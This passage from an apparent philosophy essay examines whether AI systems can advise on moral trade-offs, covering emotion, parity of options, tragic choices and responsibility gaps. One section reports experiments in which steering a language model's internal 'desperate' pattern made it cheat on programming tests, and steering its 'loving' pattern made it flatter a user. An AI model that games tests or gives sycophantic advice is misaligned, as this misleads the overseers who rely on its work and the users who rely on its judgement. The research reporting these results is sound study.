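This argument seems the most relevant of the four to an adviser that starts from a table of records. Suppose the table shows that one valley patient missed four appointments last year. An official who sees him as unreliable may assume that he would hardly use a clinic. But he missed them because his wife has dementia and he can't leave her alone. Both descriptions fit the data, but they support different conclusions about what he would lose. If the official chooses the wrong one, no social welfare function can correct the mistake afterwards.

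The argument is weakest in claiming that only love can correct a distorted view of a person. Murdoch thought that the main obstacle to seeing clearly was the "fat relentless ego", which an AI system may not have. The system could pick up other people's snobbery from the records, but the authority could also tell it to look for innocent explanations of every missed appointment, which takes thoroughness rather than love. Love would still have one advantage, because it makes people look again without being told to, even in cases that the writer of an instruction didn't think of, but no official can give 3,000 people that kind of attention.

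### Values that come from needs

Danielsen and Roeser extend Nussbaum's account to explain why AI systems cannot understand what matters to us. They adopt the philosopher Soran Reader's idea that needs are requirements we must meet or our very being is at risk. In their account, human needs give rise to important human values, and these values give rise to emotions. We value trust, for example, because we need attachments to other people. Danielsen and Roeser conclude that AI systems, which have no bodies and no needs of this kind, cannot genuinely reason according to moral values, though they might take over some reasoning about economic ones.

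They also draw on Nussbaum's earlier work on mortality, which argues that a being that cannot die cannot be courageous, and that a person's willingness to die for someone else would be "completely mysterious and obscure" to it. If that is right, sacrifices are among the things a machine is least able to understand.

One objection is that AI systems do have needs, such as electricity and data, and might come to seek money or power as a means to their goals. Danielsen and Roeser reply that a car needs fuel in the same sense, that such needs derive from human purposes, and that any values a system built on them would not be moral values.

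However, even if our values come from our needs, it doesn't follow that only a being with those needs can reason about those values. A vet can work out how lameness harms a horse without having hooves. Her own body can feel pain, which may help, but it would take a further argument, beyond the origin of our values, to show that having a body is essential for this reasoning.

Danielsen and Roeser's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From about 2005, the tax authorities used an automated system that gave extra scrutiny to families with dual citizenship and non-Western backgrounds. They demanded enormous repayments for small mistakes. Many families were ruined, some had their children taken away, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Danielsen and Roeser think compassion would have alerted officials to the injustice. It might have, but people with bodies and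 needs had built the racist assumptions into the system, and for years nobody in government responded to the victims. The example is a strong reason to have officials who listen and can stop a system, but weaker evidence that the software's lack of needs caused the harm. Danielsen and Roeser conclude that AI should at most support such decisions, which would still allow it to advise.

Danielsen (2023), in *The Emotional Risk Posed by AI (Artificial Intelligence) in the Workplace*, makes the stronger claim that AI systems can apply only instrumental values, such as numbers and measures, and not soft values, such as trust and care. A footnote excludes systems that might one day acquire "a needy nature". Her evidence is a study of a large German bank, where software called CleverLoan took over loan decisions. Default rates fell and profits rose, but the employees became messengers, lost their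 skills and found their work less meaningful.

The bank case is good evidence about what happens to staff when software replaces their judgement. It doesn't establish a limit on what AI can reason about, because the bank bought its system to predict defaults, not to consider care. Nor does the fact that all software runs on mathematical procedures, since playing a digital recording of a requiem relies on them too, and the recording can still convey grief. The more practical worry is that whatever is easy to count will crowd out the rest. The health authority can easily find out how far each patient lives from the clinic. It is much harder to put a number on the value of a nurse who has known the same families for twenty years, and an adviser working from the records may never learn about her.

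### Moral skill and a shared way of life

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, is concerned more with skill than with values. Drawing on Nussbaum, John McDowell and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle, he describes moral sensitivity as the ability to recognise which features of a situation matter morally, and how. Nobody can write it down as a complete set of rules. People learn it through practice, as they learn to play jazz, and it works somewhat like eyesight, in that they often see what matters without working it out.

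One of his examples is a care robot whose elderly patient refuses medicine. Whether the robot should tell the family depends on how clearly the patient is thinking and what the family is like. Relatives can be overbearing in countless ways, so a robot with fixed rules will eventually meet a family that its rules do not fit.

A system that learns from examples avoids this problem but has another, which Graff takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Any finite set of examples can be continued in many ways. People mostly continue in the same way because they share a biology, an upbringing and many natural reactions, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. A machine shares none of these, so it may learn the wrong lesson without anyone noticing. This has happened with image-recognition systems, which can label a panda as a gibbon after a change to the image too slight for a person to notice.

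Graff doubts that more training data would solve the problem, because moral situations include tones of voice and shared memories, which makes them much harder to put into a training example than pictures or text. He adds that we correct each other by asking "How would you feel?" and watching the response, which we cannot do with a neural network. This second point is less convincing now, because anyone can ask a language model to consider a case from the patient's side and explain its answer. But Graff can still argue that a sensible explanation is weaker evidence from a machine than from a colleague. We can predict how a colleague will handle the next case by relying on everything else we share with her, whereas a machine needs many more tests, especially on unusual cases.

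He concludes that AI systems may be feasible in limited areas of public morality, where sensitivity plays a smaller role, and gives the distribution of medical resources in a hospital as an example. The choice between the clinics does not depend on anyone's friendships or marriage, so it is probably closer to these areas than the care robot's decision is.

### Advice with a life behind it

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks machines cannot be moral because they lack a life of their own. In his main example, Adam's father Zack, a utilitarian philosopher, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treating him, he will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app that reproduces, with astounding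 accuracy, the advice a panel of ethicists would give, does what it suggests and sleeps easily.

Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate his mortgage payments, and Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about a noise in his car. Brian and Charles are not being shallow, but Adam has hardly thought at all. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains the difference by arguing that anybody could in principle solve a mathematical problem for someone else, but a moral problem belongs to the person who faces it.

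The value of moral advice also depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has faced a similar choice and banal when printed on a tea towel. We listen to people who can stand behind their words because of how they have lived, and we judge their seriousness partly from their faces and voices. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow finds it hard to imagine one that could feel remorse. He concludes that a machine can, at best, advise us as a book does.

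Many people will share his reaction to Adam, but the app's lack of feeling may not explain it. Adam would be just as shallow if he called a wise and compassionate stranger, did as she said and went to bed. A better user could ask the same app for the strongest reasons on each side, then sit with his father and think about them.

Sparrow's argument also fits private choices better than public ones. If the chair of the health authority justified the closure by saying that her own suffering had taught her which clinic mattered, the patients could reasonably complain. They are entitled to reasons that would be just as good if somebody else gave them. Sparrow accepts that factual and theoretical advice has this impersonal value, although he thinks it often fails to move people. Being like a book is also not such a severe limitation, since many people have learned from one what bereavement is like.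 But the book's author had usually lived through something, and a machine's summary was not written by anyone with such experience.

### Learning about losses second-hand

People often judge losses they have never suffered. A childless judge awards damages for the death of a child after hearing from the parents. If testimony is enough for her, it might also be enough for a machine. Memoirs, nurses' notes and inquest transcripts all contain testimony, and a language model has learned from far more accounts of grief than any official could read. These accounts overrepresent people who write well, and may include little about a valley where nobody writes about grief.

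Semler's Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), gives the fullest defence of the view that feeling is unnecessary. Semler argues that moral agency does not require phenomenal consciousness (there being something it is like to be in a given state), because a moral agent needs only four capacities and none of them requires it. These are acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, Semler takes moral understanding to be a grasp of how moral claims depend on reasons, which people show by explaining their judgements and handling new cases. A feeling of having understood is a poor guide, since we often have it when we are wrong.

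In one opposing argument, moral wrongness is likened to the colour red. A blind woman with a device that identifies colours could talk about red correctly most of the time, but she would supposedly miss connections that depend on how red looks, such as its links to moods. Semler replies that she could learn those connections from other people, and that it would be much too strict to say she lacks the concept of red.

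Semler also points out that someone who has never been a refugee can understand that being one matters morally. A defender of feeling will answer that this person has at least been frightened or homesick, and can build on that. Semler replies that ordinary sadness does not enable anyone to understand depression, so such understanding cannot come from building on one's own experience. But this shows only that ordinary sadness isn't enough. It might still be necessary, as knowing the Cyrillic alphabet is necessary but not enough for reading Russian.

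People who were born unable to feel pain provide a partial test. *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) reports that a small group of them rated described injuries about as painful as other people did, and could recognise pain in faces. They gave lower ratings than other people when they watched videos of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction. An adviser that cannot feel pain may therefore judge injuries well from good descriptions but miss those nobody has described. Among the patients, those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, which suggests that concern for others can partly make up for missing experience. However, the patients could feel fear and grief, so the study cannot show how a judge with no feelings at all would do.

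Another of Semler's supporting arguments needs care when applied to sacrifices. It comes from the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like. The difficulty in a trade-off is mostly in judging how much each option would hurt. Everyone at the health authority knows that both closures would hurt people. A system that learned that bereavement is terrible, but not how it compares with three years of untreated back pain, could not rank the options. Testimony from people who have experienced both can help here as well.

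Semler argues that existing AI systems lack mental states and have only a minimal level of moral competence. Semler also argues that delegating moral decisions to them is wrong even if their outputs are accurate, because it replaces moral action with mere behaviour. This objection may not apply to an authority that takes advice from an AI but really makes the decision itself.

### An adviser that predicts what the bereaved will say

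The strongest test of testimony is an imaginary system that could predict, word for word, how every affected person would answer any question a year after either closure. If a widow had also lived with chronic pain, it could predict which she would say was worse. It could correct an official who assumed that an old man without children would hardly be missed. This system is a counterexample to the claim that a machine needs feeling to avoid mistakes about what people care about.

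The system would still get some losses wrong if the authority treated its predictions as a measure of them. The valley's patients may be less inclined to complain than the town's. A girl whose mother died when she was six months old may later say little about it, though she lost a great deal, and the dead can't complain at all. A system told to minimise predicted complaints would close the valley clinic, possibly even if most of the deaths were there. The fault would lie in the instruction, which a callous official could also follow, but an official who felt for the silent families would be more likely to notice the fault.

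Being able to predict what people will say also does not mean knowing which parts are true. A widower may believe that his wife would have lived if he had called the ambulance sooner, when her doctors know that she would not have. A perfect prediction of what he will say would include this mistake. A good adviser has to understand his loss well enough to recognise the mistake, so it sometimes has to disagree with the bereaved.

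Suppose the adviser can do that too, and the critic says that it still does not know what grief is like. We can imagine a second adviser that has the same information but also feels the grief. If both rank the clinics in the same order, the feeling has added nothing to the ranking, though it may matter to what the authority owes the patients. If their rankings differ, the critic needs a reason to think the second is better. The feeling could have corrected an error, but it could also have introduced one, as it did for many of the people who imagined how Sheri Summers felt and moved her up the waiting list.

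### Emotion patterns inside a language model

All of this assumes that AI systems have no feelings. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have looked for something related inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave them a pattern of activity associated with each emotion, such as desperation.

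The patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great because he has taken some Tylenol and his pain has gone. The "terrified" pattern is stronger when the dose is a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000, even though the user is cheerful in both versions. Like Smith's spectator with the laughing madman, the model responds to the user's situation rather than to how he says he feels.

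To find out whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them, which they call steering. They gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, and recorded how often it cheated to pass the tests. The rate rose from about 5 per cent with the "desperate" pattern suppressed to about 70 per cent with it strengthened. Steering towards desperation could make the model cheat without any clear sign of emotion in its writing. In another experiment, strengthening the "loving" pattern made the model more sycophantic. When a user claimed his paintings predicted disasters, it told him he had a profound gift instead of politely disagreeing.

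This is a problem for an authority that wants an adviser without human distortions, because a system can behave as desperate people do even if it feels nothing. The "loving" result also shows that something that works like affection can make advice worse. If the authority can inspect its adviser in this way, it should check whether strengthening these patterns changes which clinic the system recommends.

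Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply subjective experience. One reason for caution is that the same method would extract patterns for hunger or physical soreness, and nobody would conclude that the model was hungry. The model learned to predict human writing, and predicting what characters will do next requires keeping track of their emotions. A novelist can likewise keep track of a murderer's rage without feeling it. The patterns also follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including the emotions of the user or a character in a story. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to the model's own character and did not find good evidence of one, although they acknowledge that their method could miss it if it took a different form.

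The arrangement of the patterns resembles the way psychologists map human emotions, mainly by how pleasant and intense they are. But Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a much simpler analysis of the emotion words would show something similar, so the resemblance is weak evidence of feeling. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment on these experiments, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about biological brains.

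In the preprint *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) explains the gap by separating three questions: what a state is like for the system, what it causes, and how it relates to the system's other states. Steering experiments partly answer the second question but, Zare argues, have not shown that the patterns coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act as human emotions do. A state can influence behaviour whether or not it is felt, so these experiments alone cannot answer the first question, including whether the model feels anything at all.

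Zare also notes that an emotion, unlike a belief, can't be accurate, only appropriate, and no experiment on the model's internals can establish when an emotion is appropriate. The "terrified" pattern was appropriate to 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol because that dose can kill. We would need to know how bad the closure of the valley clinic is before we could say how strongly an adviser should react to it.

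## Choices with no best option, and what is owed to those who lose

Every welfare function compared earlier ranks the options, so that of any two, either one is better or they tie. People who have to choose between clinics or patients often feel that neither option is better and that they aren't tied either. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that this can be true. Besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", she proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", which holds when two options can be compared, neither is better, and they are not equal. If the two closures are on a par, the health authority's question about which is best has no answer, and an adviser that names one is wrong however good its forecasts are.

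### The small-improvement argument

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) presents Chang's main example, which is about dessert. A diner has tasted the apple pie and the lemon sorbet, and all that matters is how good each tastes to her.

1. The pie is neither tastier nor less tasty than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is tastier than the plain pie.
3. The pie with whipped cream is not tastier than the sorbet.
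4. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, anything tastier than the pie would also be tastier than the sorbet. By steps 2 and 3, the pie with cream is tastier than one but not the other, so the two are not equally tasty.
5. So the pie is neither tastier than the sorbet, nor less tasty, nor equally tasty.

The fourth step relies on how equality works. If two parcels weigh exactly the same, adding a stamp to one makes it heavier. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies the same test to someone torn between working as an accountant and as a musician. Another $500 a year makes the accounting job better than it was, but it hardly settles which career to choose.

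The clinics seem to pass the test too. Suppose the officials have studied both closures and think neither is better, and then the bus company offers the valley one more bus a day, which makes closing the valley clinic slightly less bad. If the closures had been tied, the extra bus would have made closing the valley clinic the better choice, but few officials would think it had.

### Parity, ignorance and incomparability

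If its premises are true, the small-improvement argument rules out the three usual relations, but it doesn't establish parity. *Parity and Comparability* divides Chang's case into three parts, of which this argument is the first. Chang also has to show that the options are comparable, and that the puzzle doesn't come from the vagueness of words like "better".

The most obvious rival explanation is that one closure is better but nobody knows which. An extra bus would then naturally leave the officials as unsure as before. Chang chose desserts to exclude this explanation, because the diner has tried both and is the authority on what she likes. That seems to overrate the diner's authority a little, since people can misjudge small differences in their own enjoyment. Some philosophers hold that all hard choices come down to ignorance, though Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes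 this as a minority view. Ignorance is certainly part of the difficulty with the clinics, but I suspect most of the officials would say the choice would still be hard if they knew exactly what each closure would do to everyone.

Options can lack a common unit of value and still be comparable. Nobody can say how many evenings of television equal falling in love, but few people would struggle to choose between them. Options are incomparable only if nothing can be said about how they rank. Chang answers this possibility with the chaining argument. A terrible sculptor is plainly less creative than Mozart. If the sculptor improved in tiny steps, he could eventually be as good as Michelangelo. It seems incredible that any one of those steps could make him incomparable with Mozart, so Chang concludes that Michelangelo and Mozart must be comparable.

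Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning depends on vagueness. Similar reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness, and argues separately against that explanation. The debate is unresolved, so parity is best treated as a serious possibility rather than an established fact.

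Whether it matters to an authority depends on what each relation permits. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, proposes a test using a coin.

| How the two options relate | Does a small improvement to one settle the choice? | Does the relation permit tossing a coin? |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Yes | Yes |
| One is better, but nobody knows which | Not always | Yes |
| Incomparable | No | Yes |
| On a par | No | No, according to Chang |

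Chang thinks that when options are on a par, the reasons the world supplies have run out, and a person can create a new reason by committing to one option. Someone who commits to music, and becomes a person who cares more about art than security, has a new reason to take the musician's job. Kozlovski compares this to writing the next line of one's own story.

This is attractive for careers, but much less so for losses that fall on other people. A patient who misses out on a bed will not be consoled to hear that the hospital has committed itself to being the kind that treats the other patient. Drawing lots would probably seem fairer to him. Chang could say that fairness is a reason for the draw separate from how the two options compare. If so, she and a defender of lotteries can agree in practice. People still need to deliberate further before drawing lots, to satisfy themselves that the claims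 are evenly balanced.

Public decisions also involve many people's values. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adapts Chang's idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, and concludes that such hard choices are political. If the town's representatives and the valley's would commit to different options, somebody has to decide whose commitment prevails.

### Goodman's limit on AI

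Goodman concludes from parity that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve". The reasoning goes roughly as follows.

1. Machine learning requires an objective function, which scores each result with a single number.
2. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.
3. So a system that ranks options by such scores has no way to represent two of them as on a par.
4. When options are on a par, only a commitment can resolve the choice rationally, and only moral agents can make one.
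5. So people should resolve these choices, not AI systems.

His example is algorithmic fairness, which has several reasonable definitions. He argues that some of them are on a par. People have to commit to one before anyone can build it into a system.

The first three steps identify a real problem, and Wang agrees that systems designed to optimise cannot recognise a hard choice. Instead of using a single score, engineers can list the options that no other option beats on every count. Researchers led by Dimitris Bertsimas did this for liver transplants in the United States. They simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver may travel, discarded those that did worse than another rule on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. But Wang points out that such a list doesn't identify hard choices either. Even in an easy choice between preventing the Holocaust and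 having a piece of cake, both options would be on the list, because choosing the first means going without cake.

Goodman did not discuss large language models, which can easily write that a choice is hard. Wang thinks that they would at best predict which choices people call hard, and that the data for learning this are poor. A record that somebody chose Lisbon over Barcelona doesn't show whether she preferred it, picked it at random or talked herself into it. Checking whether a model is evenly split between two answers doesn't help either, because the split would be the same whether the options were equal or the model didn't know which was better.

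Wang's main target, however, is a system that makes the decision itself. An adviser has an easier job, because it only has to tell the authority that the difficulty exists, without having to experience or resolve it.

### An adviser that reports parity

Wang sketches a way to do that. The system holds several sets of weights, each a permissible way of balancing the objectives, and recommends an option only if it ranks best under all of them. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each have a reasonable ranking.

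In an example with invented figures, closing the valley clinic would cause 60 missed treatments, and closing the town clinic would cause 1,800 long waits. The officials agree that a missed treatment is worse than a long wait, but think it could defensibly be counted as anywhere from 20 to 40 times as bad. At 20, the missed treatments are as bad as 1,200 long waits, so the valley clinic should close. At 40, they are as bad as 2,400, so the town clinic should close instead. The system reports that the choice depends on which weight is used.

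The extra bus cuts missed treatments to 57. The range becomes 1,140 to 2,280, which still includes 1,800, so the small improvement does not settle the choice, as we would expect from Chang's argument. Closing the valley clinic comes out better under every weight only once missed treatments fall below 45. A system that used the midpoint of 30 would have reported an exact tie at the start, then made a firm recommendation once the extra bus was added.

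This probably does not detect parity in Chang's sense, since Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that a range of values cannot represent it. That is probably acceptable to the authority, which needs to know whether its answer depends on a choice between defensible weights. A more practical weakness is that somebody has to set the range. If it is too narrow, hard choices look easy, and if it is too wide, the system classes every choice as hard and gives no advice. The range should also not excuse poor forecasts, so the adviser would need to report separately how much of the disagreement better data could remove.

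Goodman could accept all of this, because an adviser that reports a hard choice hasn't resolved it. Chang similarly proposes machines that recognise hard choices and bring in a person. The "cannot" in Goodman's conclusion is too strong if it means that AI inevitably hides these choices, although a design that always gives one confident answer would hide them, and experimenters have found language models overconfident in tragic trade-offs. The "should not" is more convincing, but it depends on who is entitled to make the commitment. In the clinics case, that is the authority, and an adviser that picked a weight of 30 without saying so would have made the commitment for it.

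### The last intensive-care bed

Other choices are painful even though one option is clearly best. A hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it, a woman and a man. The woman has an 80 per cent chance of surviving with the bed and 30 per cent without it. The man's chances are 50 and 30 per cent. The bed adds 50 percentage points to her chances and only 20 to his. If they are alike in every other way that matters, she should have it, so the doctor gives it to her and the man dies.

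This is a tragic trade-off, a choice in which every option gives up something people regard as morally protected. Tuvida, in *Beyond Moral Regret Asymmetric Altruism and the Problem of Tragic Dilemmas*, reports an objection that the last-bed dilemma is a fallacy, because triage rules exist to settle it and no two patients are ever exactly alike. Tuvida replies that triage only moves the difficult decisions to doctors. That is partly right, but a simpler answer is that the objection shows at most that there is usually a best choice. It leaves open whether the hospital owes anything to the man it did not choose.

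Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that a duty may survive a decision to act on a conflicting one. He compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire, which Danaher (2022) illustrates from his own life in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Danaher believes he married on a Friday, but the certificate gives the date as 18 November 2017, which was a Saturday. Once he checks a calendar, the false belief disappears and leaves nothing to regret. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and goes to Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire. A doctor who must choose between two patients has a duty to each, and acting on one duty does not show that the other was never there. The unmet duty that survives is called the moral remainder.

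Some philosophers deny this on the ground that "ought" implies "can". On their view, the doctor could not save both, so she had no duty to save both and has left nothing undone. Tessman (2023), in *When the Heavens Fall*, rejects the principle for some duties. She calls a duty negotiable if something can replace what is lost, or if people should expect to bear such a loss in an ordinary life. The duty to keep a trivial promise is usually negotiable when someone urgently needs help. A duty to protect a person in one's care may be non-negotiable, because no other life replaces that one. If so, it still binds the doctor after a weightier duty overrides it, and she fails to fulfil it even though she chose correctly.

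Martha Nussbaum's essay *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000) separates the obvious question, what to do, from the tragic question, whether any of the options is free of serious wrong. Cost-benefit analysis can answer the obvious question, but Nussbaum thinks that people who stop there will treat a terrible cost as merely a large one. She distinguishes ordinary costs, which people have to accept, from burdens that nobody should have to bear. Asking the tragic question also directs attention to how the situation arose. A hospital that asks only who should get the bed will learn to rank patients well, but if it also asks whether it has wronged the man who did not get it, it may find out why it had so few beds and what it can do before next winter.

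An AI adviser can help with both questions if somebody asks it both. It doesn't need feelings to list the duties each option would leave unmet, or to report that no option meets them all. But if an authority asks it to rank the options, it may give the ranking without mentioning the unmet duties.

### Dirty hands

Michael Walzer made a stronger claim about politicians in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). In his best-known case, a leader who believes that torture is always wrong orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the leader is right to give the order and right to consider himself guilty afterwards. He argues that we should want leaders who will do such things when they have to, because a leader who always refused would fail the people he governs. But we should also want them to know that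 they have done wrong, because a leader who felt nothing would be dangerous.

Walzer was building on Thomas Nagel's contrast between caring about what will happen and caring about what one is doing. Tessman uses this contrast to say that people dirty their hands when they ask both what ought to happen and what they themselves ought to do, get conflicting answers, and act on the answer about what ought to happen. She notes that this position is common for administrators, including those who run health care, as well as for politicians at war.

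I doubt the doctor with one bed has dirty hands in Walzer's sense. She failed to help the man, but did nothing to him that resembles torture. It would be different if he were already in the bed and improving slowly, and she took him off the ventilator to make room for the woman. The numbers might be the same, but she would be taking away something he already had. Tessman's broader definition covers the first case too, because the doctor lets an impersonal comparison of chances override her duty to a particular patient.

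Her account also explains a limit of AI advice. A recommendation that ranks outcomes tells an official what ought to happen. If she says that she only did what the system recommended, she is treating this as if it also settled what she may do. If the system had recommended taking the man off his ventilator, she would still have to ask whether she may do that to him.

### Whether regret is only a useful habit

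A utilitarian can accept that good doctors feel terrible about the man and still deny that they owe him anything. R. M. Hare explained such feelings by their usefulness. Doctors who hate losing patients will look harder for a second bed, so it is good to train people to hate it. Doctors trained this way will feel regret even in the rare case where losing a patient was unavoidable. On this view, their regret results from a good habit and is not evidence of an unmet duty, just as a fear of heights is not evidence that a balcony is unsafe.

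One reply is to imagine a pill that removes her regret without making her less careful in future. If the feeling is only a useful habit, she has no reason to refuse the pill, yet many people would find it disturbing if she took it on the way to meet the man's family. The utilitarian can answer that this reaction comes from the same habit, and neither side can settle the argument by appealing to feelings that the other has already explained away.

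A better reply is that the man's claims do not seem to depend on how useful regret is. Tuvida cites research indicating that more deliberation tends to intensify regret, and warns that doctors who take total responsibility for every death risk burning out and becoming less able to care. In an exhausted ward, regret may well do more harm than good. If what the hospital owed the man depended on regret being useful, it would owe him less attention as its staff grew more tired. But his family would still have the same claim to an honest explanation, and he would still have the same claim to pain relief and company while he was dying.

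A sophisticated utilitarian could still defend these claims as rules that do good overall, and that may be enough for practical purposes. But the reply does establish that the remainder is more than a feeling. It includes things to do, and a doctor can do them whether or not she feels guilty. Guilt may not even be appropriate. Tuvida separates it from regret because guilt implies fault, and this doctor made no mistake. Tessman would say that she still failed. On either view, the man's family can be entitled to an explanation.

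### Susienka on bearing the weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks people in the man's position are owed something before the decision as well as after it. She writes about judges sentencing defendants, doctors whose patients need treatment, and others who already have duties to the people they decide about. Her argument has roughly these steps.

1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, which is the respect owed to people simply because they are moral agents, whatever they have achieved.
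2. When a decision of this kind could change someone's life, recognition respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. That means endorsing the decision for this particular individual while appreciating what it will mean for him.
3. An AI system cannot do this. It has no self-consciousness or emotions, and it does not share the vulnerability of the people it judges.
4. So leaving the decision to an AI system denies them the respect they are entitled to.

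She infers that people have a right to a human decision in at least some cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones.

Susienka's complaint is separate from worries about accuracy, because she grants for the sake of argument that the system always reaches the conclusion human experts would. It is also separate from worries about accountability, which are mostly about whom to blame when something goes wrong. Her complaint applies even when nothing has gone wrong and everybody knows which doctor is in charge. A patient refused a life-saving treatment on good grounds would still have this complaint if the doctor merely read out the system's result.

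Putting a person in charge of the system doesn't automatically meet the demand. Susienka expects that people with the power to overrule an AI system will seldom use it, because they will face psychological and institutional pressure to accept its results. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they barely control. Susienka also thinks that handing over these decisions harms the people who do it, because they may lose the ability to make hard judgements and the sense that they are responsible for how their society treats its members.

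Her case is weaker where she complains that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them, and says that everyone deserves "a judgment about my case". A doctor who gives the man a 50 per cent chance also relies on what happened to similar patients. If the doctor ignored that evidence, her judgement would be more personal but less accurate, and he might well prefer the statistics. The argument is more persuasive as a point about what the doctor does with the estimate. She can ask whether he is typical of those patients, and make the decision her own before she tells him.

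Susienka concedes that a society might reasonably decide that AI is the best option available, as long as it acknowledges the loss. She also concedes that some people may prefer a machine, for instance if judges in their country have a record of treating people like them unfairly. It is odd to insist on showing people a kind of respect they would rather do without, so the right she defends is probably best understood as one that people can waive.

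### Danaher on lightening the burden

Danaher starts from premises about tragic choices that resemble Susienka's but reaches a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. He accepts that moral conflicts are common and leave a remainder, and he describes three ways people cope with them. They can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic (illusionism), get someone else to make it (delegation), or make it themselves and live with the consequences (which he calls responsibilisation).

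Each approach has drawbacks. Illusionism requires self-deception. Taking responsibility can crush people, and it encourages others to blame them for a choice that had no good outcome. Delegation often works well, as when two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field ask an arbitrator to do it. But it may only move the burden to someone else. Thousands of moderators look at the most disturbing posts on Facebook so that users don't have to, and many of the moderators suffer for it.

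A machine does not suffer, so delegating a tragic choice to one could remove the burden of choosing rather than pass it to someone else. This requires us to accept a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible for the outcome. Most writers on AI treat such gaps as a problem to fix. Danaher thinks some are welcome, because if people still hold officials responsible for every result of using the machine, the officials will suffer much as they did before.

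He limits the claim to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take the competing values into account. People must keep enough decisions for themselves to stay in practice. The argument would fail for a machine that could be distressed.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation removes no responsibility. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not have been, and that nobody should have had to answer for a tragic choice in the first place. The first reply seems right, because managers who choose a reliable system after proper discussion may deserve no blame for a particular result. The second doesn't prove enough, because someone may still have to explain the man's death to his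 family even if nobody deserves blame for it.

The same gap appears in Danaher's defence of opaque systems. One objection to his view is that algorithms increase the burden, because programmers have to state exactly how much each consideration counts. He answers that designers can sometimes avoid this by building a system that doesn't show how it weighs them. That might spare officials some distress, but it would leave the losers without the reasons patient groups asked for when the UK's liver score kept ranking younger patients lower. Hiding the weights also looks very like the illusionism he criticises.

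### What the two of them dispute

Susienka and Danaher agree about more than their conclusions suggest. Both think that a correct decision can leave something to regret, and both worry that people will forget how to make moral decisions. Neither relies on machines being more or less accurate than people. Both arguments do depend on the premise that present AI systems cannot be morally responsible. Susienka objects to letting a machine decide mainly because it cannot bear the moral weight of the choice, while Danaher would hand the choice over mainly because the machine would not suffer under that weight.

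Danaher and Susienka disagree partly about the facts. Danaher thinks people handle these choices badly, with distress, scapegoating and unfair blame. Susienka thinks people should feel something when they make a life-changing decision. Both could be right, since an emotional burden can be appropriate and still be too much for someone who has to decide who gets a bed every night for a month. Better staffing, or sharing these decisions among several doctors, might help without using AI.

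The deeper dispute is over her second premise. Danaher treats the burden mainly as something bad for the person who decides. Susienka thinks the person who loses is entitled to have someone carry that burden. If so, relieving the doctor of it takes something from the patient, and her relief doesn't obviously compensate him. Danaher never directly argues that the patient has no such claim. His reply to Di Nucci assumes that if blaming the decider would be unfair, there is no further reason to want a decider.

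Danaher discusses three sailors on a raft that will hold only two, who draw lots to decide who goes overboard. Nobody judges that a particular sailor should die, yet drawing lots seems to respect all three. So recognition respect can't always require a person to endorse the particular result. It may be enough for people to endorse the procedure, knowing what it could do to each of them, and then to face whoever loses. Some hospitals proposed something similar during the pandemic, with a triage committee allocating ventilators so that bedside doctors would not have to.

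This helps Danaher only up to a point. A lottery treats the sailors as equals because it involves no reason for preferring any of them. An AI system that ranks the woman above the man does so because of something about him, and he can ask what it was and whether it was a good enough reason to let him die. Somebody at the hospital has to be able to answer him, and they can't if they have agreed that nobody made the choice.

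## How language models answer dilemmas about harming one to save others

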